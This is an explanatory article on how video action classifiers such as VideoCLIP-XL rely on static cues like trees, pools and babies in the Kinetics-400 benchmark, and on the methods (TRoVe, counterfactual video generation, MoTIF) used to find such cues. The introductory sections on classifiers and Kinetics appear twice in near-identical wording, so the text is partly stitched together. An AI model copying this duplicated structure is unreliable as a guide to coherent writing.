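# Trees, pools, toys and babies as misleading cues in action recognition benchmarks

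## How video classifiers and the Kinetics benchmark work

Action recognition is the task of assigning a video clip to one of a fixed list of actions, such as "climbing tree" or "playing violin". Researchers compare programs for this task on benchmarks, which are collections of clips that people have labelled in advance. Kinetics-400, a large benchmark that the AI company DeepMind published in 2017, contains about 306,000 YouTube clips of roughly ten seconds each, in 400 action classes. A program can do well on a benchmark while making little use of movement, because the place, objects and people in a clip often reveal the action. Relying on these cues also causes errors. In one example, a person swings with trees in view and the Kinetics label is "swinging on something", but the model VideoCLIP-XL predicts "climbing tree". Varma, Delbrouck and colleagues (2025) reported this in *TRoVe* as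 a systematic error, because the model does worse on swinging clips in which trees appear.

### How a model chooses a label

A trained classifier is a neural network with one output per class, or 400 for Kinetics-400. Engineers feed it labelled clips and adjust its weights until the output for the right class tends to be the highest. For a new clip, the network's answer is the class with the highest output. The network identifies each class by a number, not by its name, so anything that separates the "climbing tree" clips from the rest will lower the training error, whether it is the way the climber's limbs move or the presence of leaves.

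Appearance alone went a long way in the first classifiers trained on this data. Kay, Carreira and colleagues (2017), in *The Kinetics Human Action Video Dataset*, introduced the benchmark and trained three types of network on it. One of them, the two-stream network, has one half that receives single colour frames and another that receives optical flow, a computed record of how each part of the picture shifts from one frame to the next. The colour half by itself, which classifies 25 frames separately and averages the results, picked the right class for 56.0% of test clips. The flow half managed 49.5%, and the two together 61.0%. Guessing at random among 400 classes would give 0.25%. A 3D network, whose filters extend through time as well as across the picture, got 56.1%, which is no better than the averaged stills. (It worked from much smaller images, so the tie may owe as much to that handicap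 as to the benchmark.)

VideoCLIP-XL is a different kind of program, a contrastive video-language model. It consists of two networks, one for video and one for text, which each turn their input into a vector, a long list of numbers. Training pulls the vector of a video towards the vector of its own description and pushes it away from the others. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *VideoCLIP-XL*, give the standard loss for a description *t* and the video *v*⁺ that belongs to it:

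$$L = -\log \frac{\exp(\mathrm{sim}(t, v^{+})/\tau)}{\sum_{v} \exp(\mathrm{sim}(t, v)/\tau)}$$

Here sim is cosine similarity, which is 1 when two vectors point the same way. The sum runs over the matching video and the unrelated ones in the current training batch, and τ is a constant that controls how heavily the loss weights unrelated videos that are similar to the description. The loss falls as the description gets closer to its own video than to the other videos. A second term compares each video with the descriptions in the same way.

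Such a model can classify actions without any training on the classes, a procedure called zero-shot classification. Varma and colleagues put every Kinetics class name into a set of sentence templates, such as "a video of a person [label]", and combined the text vectors of the resulting sentences into one vector per class. The model predicts the class whose vector has the highest cosine similarity with the clip's vector.

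The wording of a class name directly affects a zero-shot decision, though it is irrelevant to a trained classifier. "Climbing tree" contains a noun that any single frame can match, while "swinging on something" does not. On a clip with a swinging person and plenty of foliage, "climbing tree" probably has an advantage, although nobody has shown that this happens inside VideoCLIP-XL.

Some circumstantial evidence supports the idea. Wang and colleagues criticise earlier video models of this family for treating a description as a "bag of concepts", without the relations between them, and they designed VideoCLIP-XL to do better. But much of its training text comes from still images. For over two million raw clips, they took three frames at equal intervals, had a multimodal model describe each frame, and had a language model merge those descriptions with a short description of the whole video.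 I expect text made this way to describe places, clothes and objects in more detail than movement.

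## How video classifiers and the Kinetics benchmark work

Action recognition is the task of assigning a video clip to one of a fixed list of actions, such as "climbing tree" or "playing violin". Researchers compare programs for this task on benchmarks, which are collections of clips that people have labelled. Kinetics-400, a large benchmark that the AI company DeepMind published in 2017, contains about 306,000 YouTube clips of roughly ten seconds each, in 400 action classes. A program can do well on a benchmark while making little use of movement, because the place, objects and people in a clip often indicate the action. Relying on these cues also causes errors. For example, when a person swings with trees in view, the model VideoCLIP-XL returns "climbing tree", although the Kinetics label is "swinging on something". *TRoVe* (Varma, Delbrouck and colleagues, 2025) reported this as a systematic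 error, since the model does worse on swinging clips in which trees appear.

### How a model chooses a label

A trained classifier is a neural network with one output per class, so a Kinetics-400 classifier has 400 outputs. Engineers feed it labelled clips and adjust its weights until the output for the correct class tends to be the highest. Given a new clip, it predicts the class with the highest output. Training uses only the number assigned to each class, not its name, so learning any feature that separates "climbing tree" clips from the rest will lower the training error, whether that feature is the way the limbs move or the presence of leaves.

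Appearance alone went a long way in the first classifiers trained on this data. Kay, Carreira and colleagues (2017), in *The Kinetics Human Action Video Dataset*, introduced the benchmark and trained three types of network on it. One of them, the two-stream network, has one half that receives single colour frames and another that receives optical flow, a computed record of how each part of the picture shifts from one frame to the next. The colour half by itself, which classifies 25 frames separately and averages the results, picked the right class for 56.0% of test clips. The flow half managed 49.5%, and the two together 61.0%. Guessing at random among 400 classes would give 0.25%. A 3D network, whose filters extend through time as well as across the picture, got 56.1%, practically the same as the averaged stills. (It worked from much smaller images, so the tie may owe as much to that handicap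 as to the benchmark.)

VideoCLIP-XL is a different kind of program, a contrastive video-language model. It consists of two networks, one for video and one for text, which each turn their input into a vector, a long list of numbers. Training pulls the vector of a video towards the vector of its own description and pushes it away from the others. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *VideoCLIP-XL*, give the standard loss for a description *t* and the video *v*⁺ that belongs to it, which in slightly simplified notation is:

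$$L = -\log \frac{\exp(\mathrm{sim}(t, v^{+})/\tau)}{\sum_{v} \exp(\mathrm{sim}(t, v)/\tau)}$$

Here sim is cosine similarity, which is 1 when two vectors point the same way. The sum runs over the matching video and the unrelated ones in the current training batch, and τ is a constant that controls how sharply the loss separates close matches from distant ones. The loss falls as the description gets closer to its own video relative to the others. A second term compares each video with the descriptions in the same way.

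Such a model can classify actions without any training on the classes, a procedure called zero-shot classification. Varma and colleagues put every Kinetics class name into a set of sentence templates, such as "a video of a person [label]", and combined the resulting text vectors into one per class. The model predicts the class whose vector has the highest cosine similarity with the clip's vector.

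So the wording of a class name directly affects a zero-shot decision, though it is irrelevant to a trained classifier. "Climbing tree" contains a noun that can be matched to a single frame, while "swinging on something" does not. If a clip shows a person swinging amid plenty of foliage, VideoCLIP-XL is probably biased toward "climbing tree", but this is a guess that neither group tested.

Some circumstantial evidence supports the guess. Wang and colleagues criticise earlier video models of this family for treating a description as a "bag of concepts", without the relations between them, and they designed VideoCLIP-XL to do better. But much of its training text still comes from still frames. For a large pool of raw clips, they took three frames at equal intervals, had a multimodal model describe each one, and had a language model merge those descriptions with a short description of the whole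 video. Text made this way probably covers places, clothes and objects in more detail than movement. *VidLA* (2024), which presents another contrastive model, notes that a competing method improved greatly at action recognition with an extra training loss on verbs. This would be consistent with models learning verbs poorly from ordinary captions, but *VidLA* attributes the improvement to the close resemblance between the extracted verbs and the test's class labels.

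### What eight frames keep and lose

Models often receive only a sample of a clip's frames. A ten-second clip has 250 frames at 25 frames per second, the rate Kay and colleagues used. Varma and colleagues gave each model 8 evenly spaced frames, or about one every 1.25 seconds.

Eight frames show the setting, the objects, the people, their posture at eight moments and the order of those moments. They omit what happens in between, including the speed of a movement, the path of a limb, and any event that starts and ends within a second. A swing on two-metre ropes takes a little under three seconds to go out and back, so the sample includes about two frames per cycle. A model could still infer from these frames that the person's position keeps changing while the surroundings stay still. But the frames don't show the smooth arc, and in a still, a person gripping a rope in front of a trunk looks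 similar to a person gripping a branch.

Whether a video classifier can use the order of frames depends on the model as well as on how the frames are sampled. Kay and colleagues point out that a network which classifies frames separately and pools the results cannot distinguish opening a door from closing it. Their 3D network was trained on clips of 16 consecutive frames, which preserve fine movement but cover only 0.64 seconds.

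### Top-1 and top-5 accuracy

Top-1 accuracy is the share of clips for which the model ranks the true label first. Top-5 accuracy is the share for which the true label is among the first five. The gap can be large, as with the two-stream network of 2017, which had 61.0% top-1 and 81.3% top-5 accuracy. Later trained classifiers narrowed the gap. *ActionCLIP* (2021), for example, lists 80.4% and 94.7% for the network X3D-XXL. Zero-shot models started lower. *InternVideo* (2022) reported 64.25% on Kinetics-400, up from a previous best of 56.4%.

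Kay and colleagues recommended top-5 for Kinetics because a clip may show two actions but be labelled with only one. *A Short Note about Kinetics-600* (Carreira, Noland and colleagues, 2018) reports that the organisers of the public Kinetics challenge compromised by averaging the top-1 and top-5 error rates. In image recognition, top-1 on the ImageNet benchmark is still the most widely reported figure, according to *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever* (2026), even though ImageNet has documented cases of missing second labels and overlapping classes.

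Varma and colleagues count a Kinetics prediction as correct if the true label is among the model's top five guesses. A swinging clip therefore counts as correct even if the model ranks "climbing tree" first and "swinging on something" second. It is an error only if at least five other actions rank above swinging, so their error counts leave out many wrong first guesses.

### Static cues and spurious cues

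A static cue is anything visible in a single frame, such as a place, an object or a kind of person, that a classifier can use without information about movement. Static cues can be legitimate evidence. A violin in someone's hands is strong evidence for "playing violin", and many Kinetics classes share a verb and differ only in the object, such as those for playing different wind instruments or eating different foods.

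A spurious cue is a static cue that often appears with a label in the data but does not make the label true, so relying on it causes errors when one appears without the other. Trees are an awkward example because a tree is necessary for tree climbing, but it is not sufficient, and errors arise when a model treats it as sufficient. The extent of the problem depends on the other classes in the benchmark. Seeing a guitar helps a model narrow the choice, but does not distinguish between "playing guitar", "strumming guitar" and "tapping guitar", which are separate classes in Kinetics. The two-stream network confused the first two at a rate of 35%.

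Classes also differ in how much recognition depends on movement. Kay and colleagues divided the accuracy of the flow half of their network by that of the colour half for each class. The ratio was 5.3 for "rock scissors paper" and 3.1 for "sword fighting", where movement did far better than appearance. For "making a sandwich" and "eating cake" it rounded to 0.0. A model that ignores movement loses little accuracy on "making a sandwich", but it will have trouble when two classes share a setting and only the movement separates them, as with swinging near trees.

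### How DeepMind assembled Kinetics-400

A trained classifier is both trained and tested on Kinetics. VideoCLIP-XL is mainly just tested on it, since Wang and colleagues do not list Kinetics labels among their training sources. *VidLA* compares its zero-shot results only with methods that used neither the videos nor the labels of Kinetics-400 in pretraining. If nearly every "climbing tree" clip shows an obvious tree, a trained classifier can learn from those clips to use the tree as a shortcut. A zero-shot model that learned the same shortcut elsewhere will score well on that class, and the resulting errors will appear only in the scores of other classes.

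The class list came from older datasets, the file titles of motion-capture recordings, and crowd workers who suggested better names for mislabelled clips. It mostly became more specific during collection. Kay and colleagues found that "riding mule" brought in far less irrelevant material than "riding", and they split "gardening" into "watering plants", "trimming trees" and "planting trees". They also dropped a class early if too few of its first 20 clips contained the action, typically starting with a threshold of half. These choices sensibly saved effort, but they also favoured class names that pair a verb with a visible object.

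The Kinetics team searched YouTube for videos with some of the words of the class name in the title, allowing for different word endings. Carreira and colleagues later described this as a bottleneck, since the class name was also the search query and many searches ran out of candidates. For the larger successor, Kinetics-600, they wrote several queries per class in English and Portuguese. They credited the second language with a wider range of cultures and places, which implies that the range in Kinetics-400 was narrower. A title search also depends on what uploaders thought worth naming. Someone who films a child on a rope swing in the woods may mention the rope, the woods or the child, and the video becomes a candidate for "swinging on something" only if the title contains the right words.

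YouTube videos can run for many minutes, and the Kinetics team needed ten-second clips. To find them, the team used image classifiers built from Google Image Search. In the team's example, many people search for "climbing tree", and their responses to the results indicate which pictures fit the phrase. Those pictures can then train a classifier for it. The team ran such classifiers on individual frames of each video, took the two strongest responses, and cut out five seconds on either side of each.

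This step plausibly favours clips in which the tree is clearly visible. A classifier trained on pictures that satisfied people searching for "climbing tree" should respond more strongly to a frame showing a person among a clear trunk or branches than to a close-up of hands on bark or a climber hidden by leaves. This is an inference from the procedure, not a finding reported in the Kinetics paper. Kay and colleagues did consider whether the image classifiers might reduce the visual variety of the clips, but were "not so concerned". They argued that the video's title already ties it to the action, so the exact frame may not be crucial, and that the clip contains hundreds of other frames in which appearance and movement can vary.

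The first half of that reply is reasonable where the whole video shows the same scene, because any ten seconds would do. The second half is weaker for backgrounds, because the tree will usually stay in the picture during ten seconds of amateur footage of someone in a tree. The paper doesn't measure this. One could do so by comparing how often the tree is prominent in the selected clips and in random ten-second windows from the same videos.

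Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small paid tasks, judged the candidate clips without sound. They answered yes, no or unsure to the question "Can you see a human performing the action class-name?", with the name of the class filled in. Up to five workers judged each clip, and it needed three yes answers to enter the dataset. Each batch of 20 clips included two with known answers to check the workers' accuracy.

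This is a decent safeguard against clips that show a tree but no climbing. It does less to keep real climbs that are hard to make out, since workers would tend to answer "no" or "unsure" for those. The workers also judged one class name at a time, so they were never asked whether "swinging on something" would describe a "climbing tree" clip equally well or better.

To clean up the dataset, the team kept one clip per video, then looked for duplicates across videos by comparing averaged features of 25 still frames. They used the same similarity threshold for most classes but had to adjust it for a few whose clips looked alike, including some in snow or water. The team's own adjustment is a small piece of evidence that clips in certain classes share a setting.

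To find overlapping classes, the Kinetics team repeatedly trained two-stream classifiers and inspected the most frequent confusions, then merged, split or removed classes. Confusions that remained in the published version include "riding mule" with "riding or walking with horse" (40%) and "swing dancing" with "salsa dancing" (36%). A high confusion score can mean that two classes name the same action or that two different actions share a setting, so whoever looked at the clips had to judge which it was. Finally, the team ranked the clips in each class by the classifier's confidence, which they took as a measure of how typical a clip was, and focused their manual filtering on the bottom of the ranking, where mistakes were common. Unusual but correct clips would also rank low, and it is unknown how many of them reviewers removed.

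### One label per clip

Each clip in Kinetics-400 has a single label, even if it shows two of the dataset's actions. Kay and colleagues mention people texting while driving a car, hula hooping while playing the ukulele, and brushing their teeth while dancing. Both actions in each pair are Kinetics classes, and the clip will probably appear under only one of them. *The AVA-Kinetics Localized Human Actions Video Dataset* (2020) calls the label the clip's "dominant action", but the 2017 procedure did not compare the actions in a clip to determine which was dominant. The label is the class whose search turned up the video, provided three workers agreed that the action was there.

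Researchers have added missing labels to other datasets. For *Multi-Moments in Time* (2019), crowd workers answered a yes-or-no question about each pairing of a video with a candidate verb, so one video could end up with several verbs. *An Action Is Worth Multiple Words* (2022) re-examined the validation clips from EPIC-Kitchens-100, a collection of kitchen videos, on which a model had got the verb wrong. There were 3,782 of these, or 39.1% of the validation clips. At least three annotators looked at each one and chose every verb that fitted, which produced a test set of 3,493 clips with multi-verb annotations. That proportion does not carry over to Kinetics, because kitchen verbs overlap more than most Kinetics classes do and the procedure always kept the original verb, even if no annotator chose it. The result is still a good reason to watch a clip before deciding that the model is wrong.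 Some disputed predictions on Kinetics, such as diving for a poolside clip labelled somersaulting, look different after watching the clip.

### What fifty clips can show

Kinetics-400 has 250 to 1,000 training clips per class, plus 50 for validation and 100 for testing. Of the two classes in the opening example, "climbing tree" has 1,120 clips in total and "swinging on something" has 482, which leaves about 970 and 332 for training. A classifier trained on them would see roughly three climbing clips for every swinging clip, and that imbalance alone could make it more likely to predict climbing when a clip is ambiguous.

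Researchers usually look for errors in the validation set, which has only 50 clips per class, so one clip moves a class's accuracy by two percentage points. If a model's true accuracy on a class is 50%, the accuracy measured on 50 clips can be up to 14 points too high or too low (a 95% interval). Claims about cues are even harder to test because they require comparing clips within a class. If trees appear in 20 of the 50 swinging clips, the difference in accuracy between those 20 and the other 30 has a margin of error of about 28 points either way, so chance could produce a gap of 15 points. Varma and colleagues split the validation set in two, using one part to find cues and the other to test a remedy, which leaves fewer than 50 clips per class for each.

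Anyone who wants to check a particular case can use more clips. DeepMind released the test labels in 2018, which adds 100 clips per class. Researchers can also use the training clips to test a zero-shot model that has never trained on Kinetics. If they used all 482 swinging clips, and the same share of them showed trees, the margin of error on the difference would shrink from 28 points to about 9.

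## Searching a trained model for misleading cues

Checking a cue on more clips requires suspecting it first. The list of places, objects and kinds of people that might mislead a model on any of the 400 Kinetics classes is open-ended, and someone who browses misclassified clips will mostly notice cues they already had in mind. TRoVe, the method Varma and colleagues used to find the tree case, automates the search for suspect cues. It takes a trained model and a set of labelled clips, and returns a ranked list of pairs. Each pair contains a group of similar frames and a class on which the model does worse when such frames occur.

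### From frozen clips to a ranked list

TRoVe first turns each of a clip's eight frames into a frozen clip, which is that one frame repeated eight times, and runs it through the model's own video network to get a vector. Repeating the frame gives the network the number of frames it requires without adding any movement, so whatever the vector encodes must come from the still picture. Two frames get similar vectors if this model represents them alike, though a person might judge their similarity differently.

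The next step groups the vectors with spherical K-means. This algorithm places K centres, assigns each vector to the centre whose direction is closest to its own, moves each centre to the middle of its group, and repeats the last two steps. For Kinetics-400, Varma and colleagues tried values of K from 800 to 2,400 in steps of 400. They kept the value with the best silhouette score, which is high when vectors lie close to others in their own group and far from those in the nearest other group. Ideally, the frames in each group share a visible feature, such as prominent trees.

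For a cluster *C* and a class *y*, the method splits the clips labelled *y* into those with at least one frame in *C* and those with none. The error contribution score is the accuracy on the clips without the cue minus the accuracy on the clips with it:

$$\mathrm{ECS}_C^y = \mathrm{acc}_{\neg C}^y - \mathrm{acc}_C^y$$

It ranges from −1 to 1, and a value of 0.3 means the model's accuracy on the class is 30 percentage points lower when the cue is present.

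A gap like this can arise without the model relying on the cue. Clips with trees in them might also have smaller figures or shakier camera work, and be harder for that reason. So there is a second score, the static bias score, which concerns only the wrong answers. Let *C*<sub>wrong</sub> be the frames in *C* that come from misclassified clips of class *y*, and let *ŷ*<sub>I</sub> be the wrong label that the model gave to the clip containing frame *I*. The method feeds each of these frames back to the model as a frozen clip and averages the probability of that same wrong label:

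$$\mathrm{SBS}_C^y = \frac{1}{|C_{\text{wrong}}|} \sum_{I \in C_{\text{wrong}}} \mathrm{softmax}\big(F([I, I, \dots, I])\big)_{\hat{y}_I}$$

Here *F* gives the model's score for every class, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities that add up to 1. Varma and colleagues first calibrate these probabilities with temperature scaling, which divides all the scores by one constant so that the model's confidence matches its accuracy more closely. The argument for this measure is that if a task depends on movement, the model has no grounds for confidence when nothing moves. If it still gives the wrong label a high probability, something in the still picture is causing that.

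The TRoVe score is the sum of the accuracy gap and the static bias score, and the method uses it to rank the clusters for each class. Adding them is convenient but has no deeper justification. A cue with an accuracy gap of 0.1 and a static bias score of 0.8 ranks the same as one with 0.5 and 0.4, although the second lowers accuracy five times as much. Someone who mainly wants to find the most damaging errors could reasonably sort by the gap instead.

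### An example with invented numbers

As an invented example, suppose a labelled set contains 25 clips of "juggling soccer ball" and a model gets 16 of them right. One cluster consists of frames with a goal net in the background, and 10 of the 25 clips have a frame in that cluster. The model is right on 4 of those 10 clips (0.40) and 12 of the other 15 (0.80), so the error contribution score is 0.80 − 0.40 = 0.40. The six misclassified clips have one frame each in the cluster, and the model labelled all six "shooting goal (soccer)". When shown these six frames as frozen clips, the model gives that label probabilities of 0.70, 0.60, 0.55, 0.50, 0.40 and 0.25. Their average, 0.50, is the static bias score, so the TRoVe score is 0.40 + 0.50 = 0.90.

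Another cluster consists of dim, grainy frames, and 5 of the 25 clips contain such a frame. The model is right on 1 of these 5 clips and on 15 of the other 20, which gives an error contribution score of 0.75 − 0.20 = 0.55, higher than the score for the goal nets. But the wrong answers differ from clip to clip, and the model gives them an average probability of only 0.05 on the frozen frames. The total is 0.60, so the goal nets still rank first. Poor light makes these clips hard to classify, but it doesn't suggest a particular wrong action as the goal net does.

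### A test with planted cues

Nobody has a full list of the cues that a real model has learned, so TRoVe's output on Kinetics can't be checked against one. Varma and colleagues therefore trained simple contrastive models on data in which they had planted a cue. Each training sequence shows a blue circle, 10 pixels across, moving north, south, east or west on a black background, and the model has to name the direction. In most of the "moving south" sequences, and in few of the others, they added one of three static features: a red background, a red rectangle at a random position, or a red circle in place of the blue one. A model trained on this data tends to learn that red means south, and then makes mistakes when something red moves in another direction.

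They varied the length of the sequences (2 to 10 images), the number of images that showed the planted feature, and how strongly the feature correlated with "moving south". They kept a configuration only if the task required several images and the planted feature lowered the trained model's accuracy by more than 20 points. This left 101 models. The planted feature was a red background in 42 of them, a rectangle in 46 and a red circle in 13.

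The test measures whether the images at the top of TRoVe's list for the affected class show the planted feature. Precision at 10 is the share of the first ten images that do. R-precision extends this to the first R images, where R is the total number of images with the feature, so a perfect score requires every image with the feature to rank above every image without it.

| Method | Background: first 10 | Background: R-precision | Rectangle: first 10 | Rectangle: R-precision | Circle colour: first 10 | Circle colour: R-precision |
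|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random order | 20.7 | 18.3 | 14.3 | 16.2 | 16.2 | 18.8 |
| Domino | 48.6 | 19.7 | 52.2 | 23.1 | 63.1 | 19.1 |
| George | 45.5 | 35.6 | 45.0 | 35.7 | 46.2 | 38.9 |
| Distilling Failures | 62.9 | 49.0 | 60.4 | 49.9 | 69.2 | 62.3 |
| Confidence | 61.0 | 59.5 | 97.8 | 78.0 | 58.5 | 52.5 |
| TRoVe | 100.0 | 95.0 | 97.8 | 92.8 | 100.0 | 89.3 |

Domino, George and Distilling Failures are earlier methods for finding groups of inputs on which an image classifier fails. Domino groups examples by their vectors, labels and predictions jointly, George looks for clusters within each class, and Distilling Failures fits a boundary between the correct and incorrect examples of a class. All three treat an input as a single unit, so Varma and colleagues had them rank whole sequences, then listed each sequence's images in chronological order. If two of a sequence's five images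 contain the red rectangle, the other three are listed too and lower the precision. The methods' low scores are good evidence that a search for static cues should work on single frames, but little evidence of how the methods would perform if adapted more carefully.

The confidence baseline, which Varma and colleagues adapted from earlier work on video, already works on single frames. It ranks frames by how confidently the model classifies each one when shown it as a still image, whether or not the model misclassified the clip. On rectangles, it does as well as TRoVe over the first ten images and falls behind only further down the list. Over all the models, TRoVe has a relative advantage of 28.6%, which corresponds to roughly 99% against 77% of the first 25 images.

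An ablation, in which experimenters remove part of a method to see what it contributed, gave a similar result. Precision at 10 was 76.2% with the static bias score alone and 99.1% with both scores. Varma and colleagues did not test the error contribution score alone, reasoning that it does not specifically target static cues. That test would have been the more interesting one. The accuracy gap was over 20 points in every configuration they kept, so the error contribution score alone might have found the red images nearly as well as both scores together.

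The selection of models also limits what the near-perfect scores mean. Varma and colleagues kept only models with a large accuracy gap between sequences with and without the feature, and the error contribution score estimates this same gap. In 88 of the 101 models, the association between the feature and "moving south" (Cramér's V) was 0.9 or higher, where 1 is a perfect match. The test shows that TRoVe finds a strong shortcut when there is one shortcut and four classes, but not how many false alarms to expect with 400 classes, hundreds of clusters and cues of all strengths.

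### What the search found on Kinetics-400

Varma and colleagues ran TRoVe on six contrastive video-language models. It flagged 104 cues for VideoCLIP-XL, 104 and 116 for the two sizes of ViCLIP, and 81, 66 and 36 for three versions of X-CLIP. The mean was 84.5 cues per model. They also ran it on four image-only models, which average the vectors of a video's frames and so cannot use the order of the frames. TRoVe flagged 195, 140, 111 and 92 cues for these models, a mean of 134.5.

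The difference is in the expected direction, but the two groups overlap. The larger CLIP transformer had 92 cues, the fewest of any image-only model and fewer than three of the six video models had. Larger models tended to have fewer cues than smaller ones of the same family. Varma and colleagues suggest that larger models may rely less on static features, and add that they make fewer errors overall. Having fewer errors could by itself explain the lower cue counts, because TRoVe only flags a cue where the model makes errors.

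TRoVe flagged two classes, "sneezing" and "cracking neck", in all six video models. For 185 classes, including "training dog" and "dancing ballet", it flagged nothing in any model. Sneezing and cracking one's neck are both over within about a second, so the eight sampled frames will often have missed the movement and shown the model little except a face and a room. If so, these two classes were flagged in every model partly because of how the frames were sampled. Running the search again with more frames per clip would test this.

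The two ViCLIP models share 33 flagged classes, but two unrelated lists of 104 and 116 classes out of 400 would share about 30 by chance. If several cues fell on the same class, the lists would be shorter and the chance overlap smaller. Sneezing and neck cracking are flagged for all six models, which is not a coincidence, because chance would give far less than one class shared by all six. This doesn't show that the models share a cue, since they may just find the same classes difficult.

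Models may recognise a class by something other than movement even if the class has no flags. For example, a model could identify ballet entirely from tutus and practice bars and never be wrong, as long as every ballet clip has them and few other clips do.

### What the counts depend on

A cluster and a class count as a flagged cue if the error contribution score is at least 0.1 and the static bias score is above 1/400, the probability that a uniform guess would give each label. The second condition excludes very few pairs, because the frozen frame comes from a clip to which the model has already given that wrong label, so the label's probability will usually be above 1/400. In practice, flagging depends on the error contribution score, which is an accuracy gap, and a gap of 0.1 is easy to reach when few clips are involved.

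A cue usually involves only a few clips. In the half of the data that Varma and colleagues reserved for testing a prompt-based repair, the five top-ranked cues for VideoCLIP-XL covered only 17 clips of the affected classes, or three to four per cue. If a model gets 80% of a class right regardless of the setting, and three clips of the class fall into some cluster, there is a 49% chance that it gets at least one of them wrong. Its accuracy in the cluster is then at best 67%, at least 13 points below the 80% expected on the other clips. The pair therefore passes the first threshold even though the cue has no effect.

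With hundreds of clusters and 400 classes, such accidents would probably produce more flags than the 36 to 116 reported. The released code may apply a further filter, such as a minimum number of clips, and anyone who repeats the search should check for one before comparing counts. Either way, a flag based on four clips only suggests where to look for a misleading cue.

The number of flagged cues also rises with the number of classes. TRoVe flagged 149 cues for VideoCLIP-XL on Kinetics-600 and 104 on Kinetics-400, about one for every four classes in each. One of the new cues links trampolines to errors on "backflip (human)". On a two-class chest X-ray task, where the search used fewer than 12 clusters, TRoVe flagged 4 cues for a medical model.

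A low count can also result from a very weak model, because the error contribution score can never exceed the model's accuracy on the clips without the cue. If the model gets only 5% of a class right on those clips, the score cannot reach 0.1, however much the model relies on static cues. TRoVe flagged 14 cues for VideoCLIP-XL on Something-Something V2, a benchmark of 174 classes such as "pushing something from left to right", whose designers meant single frames to be useless for telling the classes apart. Varma and colleagues attribute the low number to this design, which is plausible, but the model's top-5 accuracy of only 18.1% could also explain it.

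Using too few clusters mixes unrelated features together, while using too many splits trees across several clusters, such as one for forest paths and one for gardens. Each cluster then has fewer clips, and when TRoVe scores the forest paths, clips with garden trees count as clips without the cue, which shrinks the gap. The silhouette score measures how compact the clusters are, but the most compact grouping may not be the one in which each cluster represents a single nameable thing.

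### Labels, names and mixed clusters

TRoVe needs a correct label for every clip. Public benchmarks come with labels, but a company that wants to examine a model on its own footage has to label the clips first. Wrong or incomplete labels also distort TRoVe's results, because it counts any disagreement with the label as the model's error. Varma and colleagues acknowledge this for clips of somersaults at swimming pools, where they think the model's answer may be defensible, and they suggest using TRoVe to find labelling mistakes.

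The error contribution score also requires clips of the same class with and without the cue, so it can't be computed when every clip of the class has it. *Bias Leaves a Gradient Trail* (2026) makes the related point that an image classifier's shortcut may stay hidden when the validation data contain the same correlation as the training data, and then cause errors once the model is in use. Its method looks for spurious attributes in a model's internal representation without needing annotations of them, but so far it is a method for images.

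Each cluster is a set of frames, and a person has to decide what they have in common. To check the result, Varma and colleagues had a person name the shared feature of a cluster, for example "baby". They then ran the object detector OWLv2 on all frames of the affected class, using that name as the prompt. A frame counted as showing the feature if the detector was at least 30% confident. Finally, they measured the accuracy gap again, this time between clips with and without detections.

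This is a sensible way to check whether the cue was named correctly. If the frames actually shared something else, such as a blurred background, the gap would probably shrink once the detector sorted the clips by whether they show babies. The check is less good at ruling out chance, because it uses the same development clips that produced the flag. A cue that looked harmful because of three unlucky clips will often look harmful again.

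Even a well-named cluster can contain several things. One published cluster for ViCLIP contains both children and toy carts, and another contains both divers and pools. Each score applies to a whole cluster, so we cannot tell from it whether the child, the toy or the combination misleads the model. Testing this requires clips in which one appears without the other, or edited videos.

Newer work on image classifiers tries to find misleading cues without human judgement. *"World Knowledge" in the Weights* (2026) builds a graph of the concepts that a model has learned and the links between them. It flags a concept as spurious if the model relies on it for a class even though the two rarely occur together in an unbiased environment. Its examples come from the classes "freight car" and "hummingbird" in a standard image classifier. But somebody still has to decide what an unbiased environment would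 look like. For a class such as "swinging on something", it is hard to say how often trees should be in view.

### Generating a video that changes the answer

A misleading cue can also be a movement, which TRoVe will not find because its frozen clips contain no movement. *Back to the Feature* (Wang, Che and colleagues, 2025) addresses this problem with counterfactual explanations, which are small, meaningful changes to an input that make a model give a different answer. Here, the counterfactual is a complete new video that resembles the original, but the classifier assigns it to a different class chosen by the experimenter.

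The method uses a video generator that starts from a given first frame and turns random noise into the rest of the video. The first frame is fixed, so the result depends only on the noise. The method first adjusts the noise until the generated video resembles the original, then adjusts it further to raise the classifier's probability for the target class, with a penalty for drifting away from the original's colours. The classifier does not change. The generator's text prompt is the same for every class and never mentions the target, so the generator cannot simply illustrate the class name.

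They applied this to a classifier trained on NTU RGB+D, a dataset with 60 action classes. When the target was "kicking", the generated videos consistently showed someone stepping backward, with no kick. Many "kicking" clips in the training data show two people, one who kicks and one who moves back to dodge, so the classifier had learned to count the dodge as evidence of a kick.

This shows that stepping back can be enough to make the classifier answer "kicking". It does not show how much the classifier relies on the dodge when a real kick is visible, or how often it mislabels real clips of people backing away. Counting its answers on such clips would be an easy next step. The classifier was also only 54.2% accurate after training to make it resistant to tiny, meaningless changes in the pixels.

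That training addresses a known weakness of the approach, which is that noise invisible to a person can change many classifiers' answers. On an emotion classifier trained without it, a standard noise attack changed the prediction in 100% of cases, and the generated videos changed it in 99%. The attack also scored better on all the usual measures of similarity to the original, although its changes explain nothing. *Back to the Feature* acknowledges that the field has no accepted way to score such explanations, so for now a person has to watch the videos and judge them.

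The method is too slow for a first search on Kinetics. Generating a four-second video takes about two hours on a high-end graphics processor, so one video for each of 400 classes would take about 800 hours. The generator also first needs further training on similar footage. Every generated video starts from the original's first frame, so the setting stays largely the same. The method therefore suits questions about how people move, but it could hardly remove the trees from a clip of someone swinging.

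### Classifiers built on named concepts

Another group of methods avoids the naming problem by building the names into the classifier. *Concepts in Motion* (Knab, Marton and colleagues, 2025) presents one called MoTIF. A vision-language model lists objects and actions from a sample of the training videos, such as "bow", "mount" and "shoot", and these words form a fixed bank of concepts. For a new video, MoTIF measures how well each short stretch matches each concept, follows every concept separately over time, and computes the class scores from the results. A user can then see how much each concept contributed to the answer.

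A user can also switch a concept off to see whether the prediction changes. In one clip of a person applying lipstick, MoTIF predicted "shaving beard". The concept "barber chair" had a high value, apparently because the person was sitting down, and setting it to zero corrected the prediction. A static cue like this would be hard to identify in an ordinary classifier, which has no named concepts to switch off.

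Knab and colleagues tested such interventions more broadly. On Breakfast, a set of cooking videos, removing the most influential concept changed the prediction in about half the clips, while removing a random one changed it in about 3%. They also took 30 misclassified clips whose true class was among the top five predictions and edited up to four concepts by hand. This corrected 80% of the errors on Breakfast and 83% on another benchmark, HMDB51. These repair rates show that the concepts affect the prediction, but they don't measure how well the method would find unknown errors, since the editors already knew the clips were misclassified.

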